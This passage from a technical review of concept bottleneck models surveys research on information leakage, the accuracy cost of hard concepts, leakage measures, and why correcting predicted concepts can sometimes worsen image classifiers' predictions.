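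That comparison gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single number named after one feature of the X-ray therefore carried most of the model's information about the grade. On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues also estimated how much each concept contributed to the predictions. The estimates for the joint model agreed poorly with those for a model that used the true concepts ($R^2=0.24$), while those for the sequential model agreed somewhat better (0.47).

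Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only way to get a bottleneck that works as intended. They considered sequential training fairly safe from leakage because the concept predictor learns without access to the label. But their sequential X-ray models did at least as well as the true concept in all ten cases, with errors up to 0.09 lower.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models leak too. Their models classified handwritten digits as odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A label predictor trained on the soft concept values still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

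This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Images of other digits lie at different distances, so the probabilities preserve part of the layout of the data. The "four" value had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The leakage occurred even though the concept predictor was not trained to help predict the label.

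Meaningless concepts produced the same effect. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes and treated which side of a plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, soft values predicted whether a digit was even with 92.4% accuracy, and true yes-or-no values with 78.3%. A network using all the pixels reached 99%. The result for yes-or-no values is not leakage under the definitions above, because the true values carry the information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* nevertheless treats such irrelevant hard concepts as a leak. Either way, a concept's usefulness to the label predictor is poor evidence that its name is relevant to the task.

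Another experiment left out a concept that the label depended on. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label was "yes" when at least two were true. Two concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they differ the label can only be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from two concepts is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its values also helped to predict the missing concept, with an area under the ROC curve of about 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Even in a bottleneck with all three concepts, each value predicted the other two with an area of 63% to 67%, although the true concepts were independent.

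Two natural fixes for leakage failed. Adding an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck didn't reliably capture the missing concept. Removing correlations between the concept representations left leakage in place, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

### When uncertainty is useful

Thresholding would have prevented most of this, but it discards information that a user may want. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* shows both effects on small artificial datasets. In one dataset, where the concept was absent from every point, soft values gave 98.1% accuracy on the label and hard values gave 47.4%, almost exactly as in the worked example.

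In another dataset, all the points in one class lay where the concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was evidence for that class. Soft values gave 99.7% accuracy and hard values only 51.9%, because thresholding turned every uncertain case into a yes or a no.

The proposed remedy runs the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, thresholds each output, and averages the votes. A split vote indicates uncertainty. Accuracy was 95.2% on the dataset where uncertainty mattered and 48.7% on the one where the concept was always absent. Averaging the outputs without thresholding still leaked, with 97.9% accuracy on the second dataset. The share of votes is also a continuous number, so it may leak on richer data.

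### Hard concepts that depend on one another

Havasi and colleagues kept the concepts hard and tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. Because the label predictor trains only on true concept values, it cannot learn that probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 mean different things.

They traced the lost accuracy to two causes, one of which is that concept predictors usually treat concepts as independent once the input is known. Suppose a beak is either hooked or conical, and the model gives each option a 50% chance. Drawing the two values separately produces a beak that is both or neither half of the time. An autoregressive concept predictor avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, each one given those before it:

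$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}).$$

Once the model has sampled "hooked", it can give "conical" a very low probability. If a person corrects a concept that comes late in the order, the model gives more weight to samples that fit the correction, so earlier concepts change too.

The bird results below count the concepts as correct only if the model gets all 112 right for a photograph.

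| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

When trained with the least weight on concepts, the soft model almost never predicted every concept correctly, but it still named the species correctly for 82.1% of photographs. The hard autoregressive model's species accuracy was within a percentage point of the best soft model's, and it predicted concepts far better. The comparison slightly favours the hard models, since Havasi and colleagues gave them a two-layer label predictor and the soft models a linear one. The autoregressive model also took roughly five times as long to train on birds as the soft models.

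The other cause was missing concepts. For these, Havasi and colleagues added a residual pathway of yes-or-no units without names, 100 of them for the birds. They measured how much the model needs this pathway with a completeness score,

$$\mathcal C=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)},$$

which is 1 when the named concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label and 0 when they contain nothing relevant. A user who wants predictions based only on named concepts can switch the pathway off, and a small network then guesses its values from those concepts.

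When they trained models on only some of the concepts, the pathway closed the gap in accuracy between hard and soft models. When the task was to score hospital patients' risk of deterioration, corrections worked as well as they did in a model trained on every concept. On birds, corrections worked less well if the model had only one or two groups of named attributes. The pathway leaves the unnamed information in the model but moves it to units that a person correcting the concepts doesn't overwrite. Espinosa Zarlenga still holds that such a pathway may carry both kinds of leakage.

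### Measuring leakage

A simple measure is the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models (2025)* defines leakage as

$$\Lambda=\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}},\,0).$$

In the worked example this is 50 points. But a model can leak and still score zero if its mistakes about concepts lower accuracy more than the leaked information raises it.

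*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer? (2025)* tests for leakage by ranking concepts from least to most correlated with the label. Starting with the first few, it trains one classifier on the concepts' true values and another on their predicted values, compares how well they predict the label, and repeats the comparison as it adds concepts. The first concepts should be of little use for predicting the label, so a large gap between the classifiers at that stage suggests leakage. For example, a model might encode the name of a basketball team in its value for "young" and use it to predict "male".

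Another test shuffles the concepts so that their values no longer match their meaning. A model that predicts from the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no sign of leakage in its own model on this test, but strong leakage in a CBM that uses continuous concept scores from CLIP instead of human labels.

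Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what the predicted concepts reveal about the label once the true concepts are known:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C).$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models (2024)* uses the same quantity. One can estimate it by training a classifier on the true concepts and a second on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their average log losses.

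This quantity detects leakage that comparing single concepts misses. In the cat and dog example, both scores might rise and fall together across photographs, perhaps with the lighting. Neither score alone would then be of much use in identifying the animal, but the difference between them could be enough. The measure also detects leakage in a model with poor concept predictions, because the classifiers receive the true concept values.

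Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they set leakage at 30 levels. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced the leakage. The classifier affected how steadily it fell, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, which shows how noisy the method can be.

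Even a perfect estimate of leakage would need interpretation. In the dataset where one class had concepts that couldn't be determined, a well-calibrated prediction of 0.5 gives the label predictor information that the true yes-or-no value doesn't. The measure counts this information as leakage, although 0.5 accurately expresses the uncertainty about the concept.

The most useful leakage measure for model editing is one that predicts the effects of corrections. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) propose two scores. The concepts-task leakage score measures extra information about the label, and the interconcept leakage score measures extra information about other concepts. They found that both strongly predict how models behave under interventions and outperform existing measures. A developer could therefore use the scores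 to compare models before asking an expert to correct anything.

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to study concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. These models pass extra information about the label by design. The scores showed that the models also leak information between concepts, which makes it harder to predict what changing one concept will affect.

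### Why predicting a concept does not create a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage comes from the training objective. Training a unit to predict a concept ensures that the concept can be recovered from the unit, but does not limit what else the unit encodes. For example, the sign of a unit's score can show whether a bone spur is present while the score's magnitude encodes something unrelated. A unit could even encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

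Their remedy adds a penalty for any information about the input that the true concept doesn't account for. Writing $z_j$ for the representation of concept $j$, the aim is

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0.$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. In the worked example, 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to scores of about 2.2 and 0.85. The noise alone would reduce the label predictor's accuracy from 100% to about 75%. As the penalty pulls both scores towards 3, accuracy approaches 50%.

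Because the targets are fixed, a person can also correct a concept by entering the value that the model was trained to produce. Koh and colleagues instead had to choose percentiles of the training scores.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by hiding some factors from the concept list and measuring how much the bottleneck still revealed about them. The table gives the share of uncertainty about the hidden factors that the bottleneck removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. All of these factors help predict the label.

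| Images | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects with controlled properties) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes in coloured rooms) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of everyday image) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
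| AwA2 animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two controlled datasets, the penalty removed the hidden information completely, and accuracy collapsed because the remaining concepts contained little information about the label. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed hardly any of the measured information but still lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when the data vary widely.

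The amount of leaked information also does not reliably indicate how much the label predictor gains from it. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, the hidden information fell to 2.5%, but this was enough to make up for everything the concepts lacked and keep label accuracy at 100%.

Ordinary CBMs also kept information irrelevant to the label. In Shapes3D, for example, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about scene orientation. Even the weakest penalty eliminated this irrelevant information. In simulated corrections, models with a weak or medium penalty did best overall, while correcting several concepts in an ordinary CBM sometimes caused intervention harm. On the animal photographs, where every model leaked little, all the methods responded to corrections in nearly the same way. This fits the finding of Parisini and colleagues that leakage predicts behaviour under intervention.

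Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a broader penalty. Their objective is to maximize

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta I(X;C),$$

where $Z$ is the network's internal representation and $C$ the predicted concepts. The last term penalizes all information that the concepts carry about the input, including information about the concepts themselves, and the other terms have to protect what is worth keeping. One difficulty is that $I(C;Y)$ rewards any information about the label, leaked or not. In the worked example, it would reward the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues acts directly on that difference, because the true concept is the same in both cases.

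Galliamov and colleagues added their penalty to several kinds of CBM and reported that the models leaked less and responded better to corrections. Accuracy on birds rose in every case, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for a soft joint model. On a smaller set of everyday objects, a soft joint model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, almost matching a dense network's 86.6%. Results on animals were mixed, and several models lost up to about a percentage point. The gains suggest that some of the information the penalty removed did not help the models classify new images.

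### What hard concepts cost in accuracy

The price of hard concepts varies widely between tasks. The table compares soft joint models with hard ones, before any corrections.

| Task | Study | Soft, joint | Hard | Hard, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Havasi and colleagues | 82.7% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Hospital risk scores | Havasi and colleagues | 48.0% | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| Birds | Galliamov and colleagues | 70.8% | 65.0% | 76.1% |
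| Animals | Galliamov and colleagues | 87.6% | 85.3% | 88.4% |
| Birds, some attributes hidden | Almudévar and colleagues | 77.6% | not tested | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, some attributes hidden | Almudévar and colleagues | 73.8% | not tested | 68.9% |
| MPI3D, some factors hidden | Almudévar and colleagues | 99.9% | not tested | 24.2% |

In the first four rows, simple hard models lose between 1.4 and 5.8 points, and autoregressive prediction recovers most or all of the loss. The bird results may overstate the benefit of autoregressive prediction, because with species-level labels the first few attributes can be enough to predict the rest.

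The soft model's advantage also depends on how it is trained. When Galliamov and colleagues trained the concept predictor and label predictor independently, the hard bird model reached 64.4% and the soft one 63.9%. Soft values gave no advantage because a label predictor trained only on true concept values cannot learn to exploit leaked information.

The loss of accuracy is largest when important concepts are missing, as the MPI3D result shows. The named concepts can't supply information they don't contain, however the model predicts them, which is one reason Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as benign. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the gap between soft and hard accuracy as a diagnostic. If soft values predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept list may be irrelevant or too coarse, and an expert can look for concepts to add or split. In the worked example, the expert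 would find $u$ and name it, and even a hard bottleneck could then predict every label correctly.

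## Experiments on when correcting a concept makes predictions worse

Correcting concepts can lower accuracy on real photographs too. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained a joint CBM with soft values to recognise 50 kinds of animal from nine concepts, including "stripes" and "flippers". Correcting all nine lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%. A separate classifier trained on the true concept values reached 76.4%, so those values contained enough information to do better. The CBM's label predictor had learned to rely on the soft values, which the corrections overwrote.

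Many newer designs keep unnamed information that a correction doesn't delete. A hybrid model has a residual pathway of unnamed units alongside the concept values. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. A correction selects one of the two vectors, but both carry information about the image. Researchers have disputed since at least 2022 whether people can rely on corrections to such models, and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has contributed to both sides.

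### Corrections on noisy photographs

In 2025 the dispute widened to include changed inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on clean bird photographs, using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. They then set up to 10% of the colour values in each test photograph to their minimum or maximum, making the images grainy. The simulated expert still supplied the true concept values, as a radiologist might for a noisy but readable X-ray. In the table, IntCEM is a concept embedding model that also trains on simulated corrections, and MixCEM is the remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose.

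| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid model | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| IntCEM | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

Noise made every model nearly useless before correction. Correcting all the concepts brought the joint CBM back to exactly its accuracy on clean photographs, but the hybrid model reached only 24.3%. A separate classifier given only the 22 true concept values would have reached 87.6%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this failure leakage poisoning. Corrections still raised the hybrid model's accuracy, but most of their benefit was lost.

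Correcting concepts makes predictions worse in some models because the label predictor still receives information from the noisy image. In a joint CBM, a correction sets the concept to a constant, such as 1 for "present", so once every concept is corrected, the label predictor receives the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy. In a hybrid model, the residual units keep their values from the noisy image. In a concept embedding model, the vector selected by the correction also comes from that image. The label predictor was trained on values from clean photographs, and noise makes these values unlike any in its training data.

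Leakage poisoning can occur even when no concepts are missing. The full set of 85 animal concepts determines the species, yet a concept embedding model with all 85 corrected reached only 44.8% accuracy on noisy photographs, compared with 99.5% for a joint CBM. These gaps would probably be smaller in a clinic, because both datasets assign concept labels by species, which makes the true concept values unusually informative.

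### Reducing the residual when the model is uncertain

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues noticed that concept predictions became much less certain on noisy photographs. MixCEM, short for "mixture of concept embeddings model", uses this as a warning sign. For each concept $i$ it learns a fixed vector $a_i^+$ for "present" and another, $a_i^-$, for "absent", which are the same for every image. It adds a residual $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ computed from the image, and gives it less weight when the concept prediction is uncertain:

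$$e_i^{\pm}(x)=a_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $H$ is its entropy in bits. A prediction of 0.95 gives the residual a weight of about 0.71. At a prediction of 0.5 the weight is zero, so a correction inserts a constant vector, just as it inserts a constant number in an ordinary CBM.

An extra training loss measures how well the label predictor does with only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concept values. Training also drops residuals at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them. Lowering the weight of the extra loss made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy photographs. Removing the random dropping made little difference on the bird data. Corrections still worked well when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept the extra loss but removed the loss that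 trains concept predictions.

When every concept was corrected, MixCEM was more accurate than the classifier that used only the true concept values, by about 3 percentage points on noisy bird photographs and about 9 on clean ones. Its residual therefore helped less on the noisy photographs but did little harm there. With 60% of the concept groups corrected, MixCEM reached 68.6% accuracy on the noisy photographs, compared with 55.5% for the classifier and 29.7% for the ordinary concept embedding model.

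MixCEM's advantage held for other kinds of shift. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced photographs to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the other embedding models. On Koh and colleagues' bird photographs with shifted backgrounds, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than 10 points when all 22 concepts were corrected.

MixCEM's designers set the standard that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier given only the corrected values. MixCEM fell short of this on noisy everyday images whose concept labels came from CLIP. On clean photographs with no corrections, it was up to about 2 points less accurate than the best concept-based model. It also can't help when a photograph is so degraded that the expert can't identify the concept either, because then nobody can make the correction.

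### The case for benign leakage

A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga, writing alone, argued that the field was wrong to treat leakage as a defect to remove, because concept lists are normally incomplete and the missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow. Researchers should instead aim to control how it gets there. On this view, leakage is benign when it meets two conditions.

Write $C$ for the true concepts, $\hat C$ for the predicted ones and $Z$ for the residual units of a hybrid model. The first condition, sufficiency, is

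$$I(Y;Z\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The residual contains everything the input reveals about the label that the named concepts don't. The second, localisation, is

$$I(Y;\hat C_i\mid Z,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}),$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for all concepts except the $i$-th. What a concept adds to knowledge of the label must be in that concept's own value, where a correction can change it. Suppose the residual also encodes whether a bird has black wings. The wing value then adds nothing once the residual is known, so the left side is close to zero and localisation fails.

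To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction loss to training. It measures the label error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(c,z(x)),\,y\big)\big].$$

This resembles the extra loss in MixCEM but keeps the residual, and it works with any concept-based model. An independent bottleneck already trains its label predictor this way, but without a residual.

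The loss encourages sufficiency for a simple reason. If the label predictor is flexible enough, and a correction leaves the residual alone, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

$$H(Y\mid C,Z)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;Z\mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual. No similar proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions. Training supplies the true concept values in known places, so reading them there is simpler than encoding them again in the residual.

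The experiments again used 22 bird concepts. Some leaky models, including concept embedding models trained with random corrections, gained at least about as much from corrections as a strict CBM. Others, including a hybrid model with 500 residual units, gained nothing. When the hybrid model was trained with the full-correction loss, its accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. It started at 73.31% before any correction, compared with 47.61% for an independent CBM, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of 93.65% for the hybrid model and 93.90% for the independent CBM.

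Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models used concepts in the same way. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in the hybrid model's label predictor were also among the five largest in the independent CBM's. The average overlap between two independent CBMs trained from different random starts was 4.45. Without the full-correction loss, the hybrid model's overlap was only 2.01. This is good evidence that the hybrid model relies on sensible concepts for each species. But the comparison ranks weights individually, so it doesn't rule out that 500 small weights on residual units could together outweigh the five large ones.

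Another test used a network with no loss for predicting concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in its second-to-last layer and, when computing the full-correction loss during training, overwrote them with the true concept values. After training, correcting those units improved the network's predictions. Without correction, the units also predicted their concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of about 81%. The result shows that a fairly ordinary architecture can learn to accept corrections, but training still required concept labels, so it doesn't show that one can correct a dense network already trained without them.

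The paper also answers the objection that a leaky model's reasoning is hidden from its users. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions either, and is much less accurate. This argument is stronger for explaining the correct label than for explaining the model, because a person can work out a strict model's prediction from its concept values, even when that prediction is wrong. In a hybrid model with a linear label predictor, a person can work out how much a correction will change each species' score, but whether that is enough to change the predicted species depends on the residual, which nobody can interpret.

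The defence has two other limits. First, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may cause trouble when inputs shift and that models may exploit shortcuts. The paper does not try to refute these concerns, so its experiments do not address the earlier findings on noisy photographs. Second, in a test with nine animal concepts, some soft models trained with the full-correction loss also became less accurate at first as concepts were corrected. Corrections overwrite the leaked information in these models, so the result fits the older worry about soft values.

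### Why partial corrections matter

The full-correction loss prepares a model for an expert who checks every concept, but few experts will do that because a model may have hundreds of concepts. A radiologist who notices one false bone spur will correct it and look at the new grade. The other values will still be predictions, some of them wrong, and the label predictor may never have been trained on that combination. For instance, a person may correct a bird's wing colour to black while the model still predicts a white belly, even though no bird in the training data has both.

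Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied these intermediate states. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. Let $\hat c^{(S)}$ be the concept values after a person has corrected the set $S$, with the residual $z$ unchanged. The average loss and the intervention harm are

$$R_S=\mathbb E\big[L\big(y,f(\hat c^{(S)},z)\big)\big],\qquad \eta(S)=R_S-R_\varnothing.$$

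A positive $\eta(S)$ means the model does worse on average with the concepts in $S$ corrected than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues call this endpoint harm if $S$ contains every named concept and partial harm if it contains only some of them.

They first prove that benign leakage does not rule out harm. Their construction has a single named concept $c$ and a hidden factor $u$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is $y=c+10u$, with the numbers chosen for convenience. The residual is 0 if the predicted concept and $u$ are the same and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor must compare the residual with the concept value to recover $u$. The table shows a case in which both $c$ and $u$ are 1 but the model predicts that the concept is absent.

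| State | Concept value | Residual | Inferred hidden factor | Predicted label (true label 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong concept value causes a prediction error of one unit, and correcting it raises the error to ten. The model computed the residual from its original concept prediction, so comparing the residual with the corrected value gives the wrong hidden factor. If the concept predictor is wrong in 1% of cases, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and the residual carries about 92% of the missing information. Replacing 10 with a larger number increases the harm without limit.

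Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The theorem shows that a good label predictor is not enough either, since corrections can do harm even with the best possible predictor for the model's uncorrected values. This harm can be arbitrarily large, but the model is wrong in 1% of cases both before and after correction, so the correction enlarges existing mistakes without creating new ones. Sufficiency also holds only approximately, and in this construction the harm disappears if it holds exactly. The theorem does not settle whether exact sufficiency and localisation would together prevent harm.

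### How often partial corrections do harm

Verghese and colleagues began with artificial data to test whether correcting concepts can make trained models' predictions worse. The models had five named concepts, but the label also depended on two to fifteen unnamed ones. Having only five named concepts let them test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without any special training, 84% of the orders led at some point to worse predictions than making no corrections. With the full-correction loss, correcting all five concepts no longer made predictions worse on average, but correcting only some of them still could.

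Their remedy penalises every step that makes a prediction worse. If $\ell_S$ is the loss on one training example after correcting the set $S$, the monotonicity loss is

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{j\}}-\ell_S)\big],$$

where the average covers training examples and random choices of the set $S$ and the next concept $j$. If no step ever raised the average loss, no set of corrections could be harmful. Training can only sample a few steps at a time, since 50 concepts allow $2^{50}$ sets of corrections. The penalty adjusts the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model might lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

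On the artificial data, adding this loss to the full-correction loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Used alone, this loss was less effective than the full-correction loss at reducing endpoint harm.

For the bird experiment, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes and trained three hybrid models on each list: one with neither loss, one with only the full-correction loss, and one with both. The concept labels described individual photographs instead of species, so they did not automatically identify the species. For each model, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on the test photographs at each step.

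Without either loss, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, the same correction lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state before all the attributes were corrected, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced these last two figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Accuracy before correction stayed close to 78% in all three cases.

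These harms are small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true species, so a rise of 0.0054 lowers a typical probability of 70% to about 69.6%. The endpoint harm of 0.0198 would lower it to about 68.6%. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step, so the 91.2% shows that slight harm is common but doesn't measure how often a correction would mislead an expert. The largest harm is also the highest of thousands of measurements per model, and selecting the highest tends to pick out chance variation.

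The benefits are just as small, which may be more of a problem for these models. After training with the full-correction loss, correcting all 50 attributes would raise a probability of 70% to only about 70.1%, so a person would gain almost nothing by checking them. Corrections helped far more in the earlier bird experiments, but there each one gave information about the species as a whole. Labels for single photographs are also noisy, so some corrections may have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

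An average loss, like average accuracy, can hide individual predictions that a correction makes worse. The harm measure does not show how often this happens, although the monotonicity loss penalises increases in loss on individual training examples.

Corrections did more harm when the listed attributes gave less information about the species. The artificial data showed the same pattern for endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not for the largest partial harm. This supports the view that missing concepts make corrections less reliable. The residual can improve a hybrid model's predictions more when the concept list is incomplete, so the model is more likely to learn combinations of residual and concept values that a correction can break.

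The full-correction loss also made the concept predictions less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the monotonicity loss lowered it only to 0.146. The bird experiment gave the full-correction loss a weight of 1, whereas tuning in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments had chosen 5 for hybrid models. A higher weight might have changed the results on birds, but on the artificial data it mainly reduced endpoint harm. The comparison also left out models trained on random partial corrections, as concept embedding models often are. Such training is the obvious alternative to the monotonicity loss because it also exposes the label predictor to mixtures of true and predicted values.

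### Updating the residual along with the concepts

In the constructed example, a correction makes the prediction worse because it changes the concept but not the residual. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) lets the residual change too. In a stochastic bottleneck, correcting one concept updates related concepts, and this model applies the same updating rule to the residual units. A correction therefore also shifts the expected scores of the residual units that vary with the corrected concept. The model estimates how the scores vary together separately for each image. In principle, this could fix the constructed example, where the residual should switch whenever the concept does. The residual should move in the same direction as the concept for images with $u=0$ and in the opposite direction for images with $u=1$.

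Before any correction, the model was much more accurate than bottlenecks without a residual. With 22 bird concepts it reached 68.2%, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic bottleneck and 64.8% for both a concept embedding model and a dense network. With nine animal concepts it reached 91.8%, compared with 68.4% for the stochastic bottleneck and 92.5% for the dense network. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%. The model also did better than the concept embedding model when they corrected only a few, which is the more realistic case.

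These results came from a model with 20 residual units, trained with the full-correction loss. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 residual units and left out that loss, correcting more concepts hardly changed accuracy. With the loss, the larger model gained about as much from corrections as the smaller one. Letting corrections reach the residual was therefore not enough to make the label predictor use them. The main comparisons do not include the same model with its residual held fixed, so they cannot separate the benefit of updating the residual from the benefit of the loss.

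Updating values that nobody has checked can also introduce errors. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly lowered the area under the ROC curve for the concept values overall, and further corrections raised it. The same happened with a stochastic bottleneck without a residual when it had all 85 concepts. Marcou and colleagues report accuracy averaged over randomly chosen corrections, and this average can rise even if making the corrections in many of the possible orders worsens predictions. Applying the harm measure of Verghese and colleagues to this model would show whether updating the residual makes partial corrections safer.

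## Tests of whether concept scores measure what their names say

Every edit to a CBM relies on the concept names being right. Suppose a developer wants a ship classifier to stop relying on water and sets the weight on "water" to zero. This works only if the "water" value tracks water and no other value does. Take an invented model with

$$\text{ship score}=2\times\text{water}+3\times\text{boat},$$

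whose "boat" value is 1 whenever the photograph shows water. An empty sea scores 5. After the edit it still scores 3, all of it because of water. And if the "water" value really tracks the colour blue, the edit makes the model rely less on blue instead.

A wrong concept name can also cause a correct intervention to make the prediction worse. The same model may have learned a positive weight from "boat" to "beach" because its "boat" value indicates water. If a person correctly sets "boat" to 0 for an image of a beach without boats, the score for the right label, "beach", falls.

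Knab and colleagues distinguish what a concept means from how a model detects it in data. A developer can define a concept by choosing a word for it, but only tests can show what the model detects. The usual test is concept accuracy, the share of predicted concept values that match the labels, but it misses several kinds of fault.

### Birds with one attribute changed

A model trained on species-level bird labels can score well on concept accuracy without detecting any attributes, because once it recognises a blue jay, it can reproduce the list of attributes that all blue jays share. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 38,400 synthetic images of birds that each have one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

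Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at a time from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird that is easy to draw with a yellow crown. The generator makes an image by repeatedly predicting noise and removing it. Wherever the predictions for the two images were similar, the method averaged them. It averaged less as the images took shape, and Bader and colleagues discarded the image of the second bird at the end.

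They used only 33 species that the generator drew reliably. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images, used a question-answering model to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 images with the highest confidence scores. People then checked a sample for each attribute, which left 768 combinations.

The table shows how often models predicted the new attribute and how often they still predicted the one it replaced. Concept accuracy is measured on ordinary bird photographs.

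| Model | Concept accuracy | New attribute predicted | Replaced attribute predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
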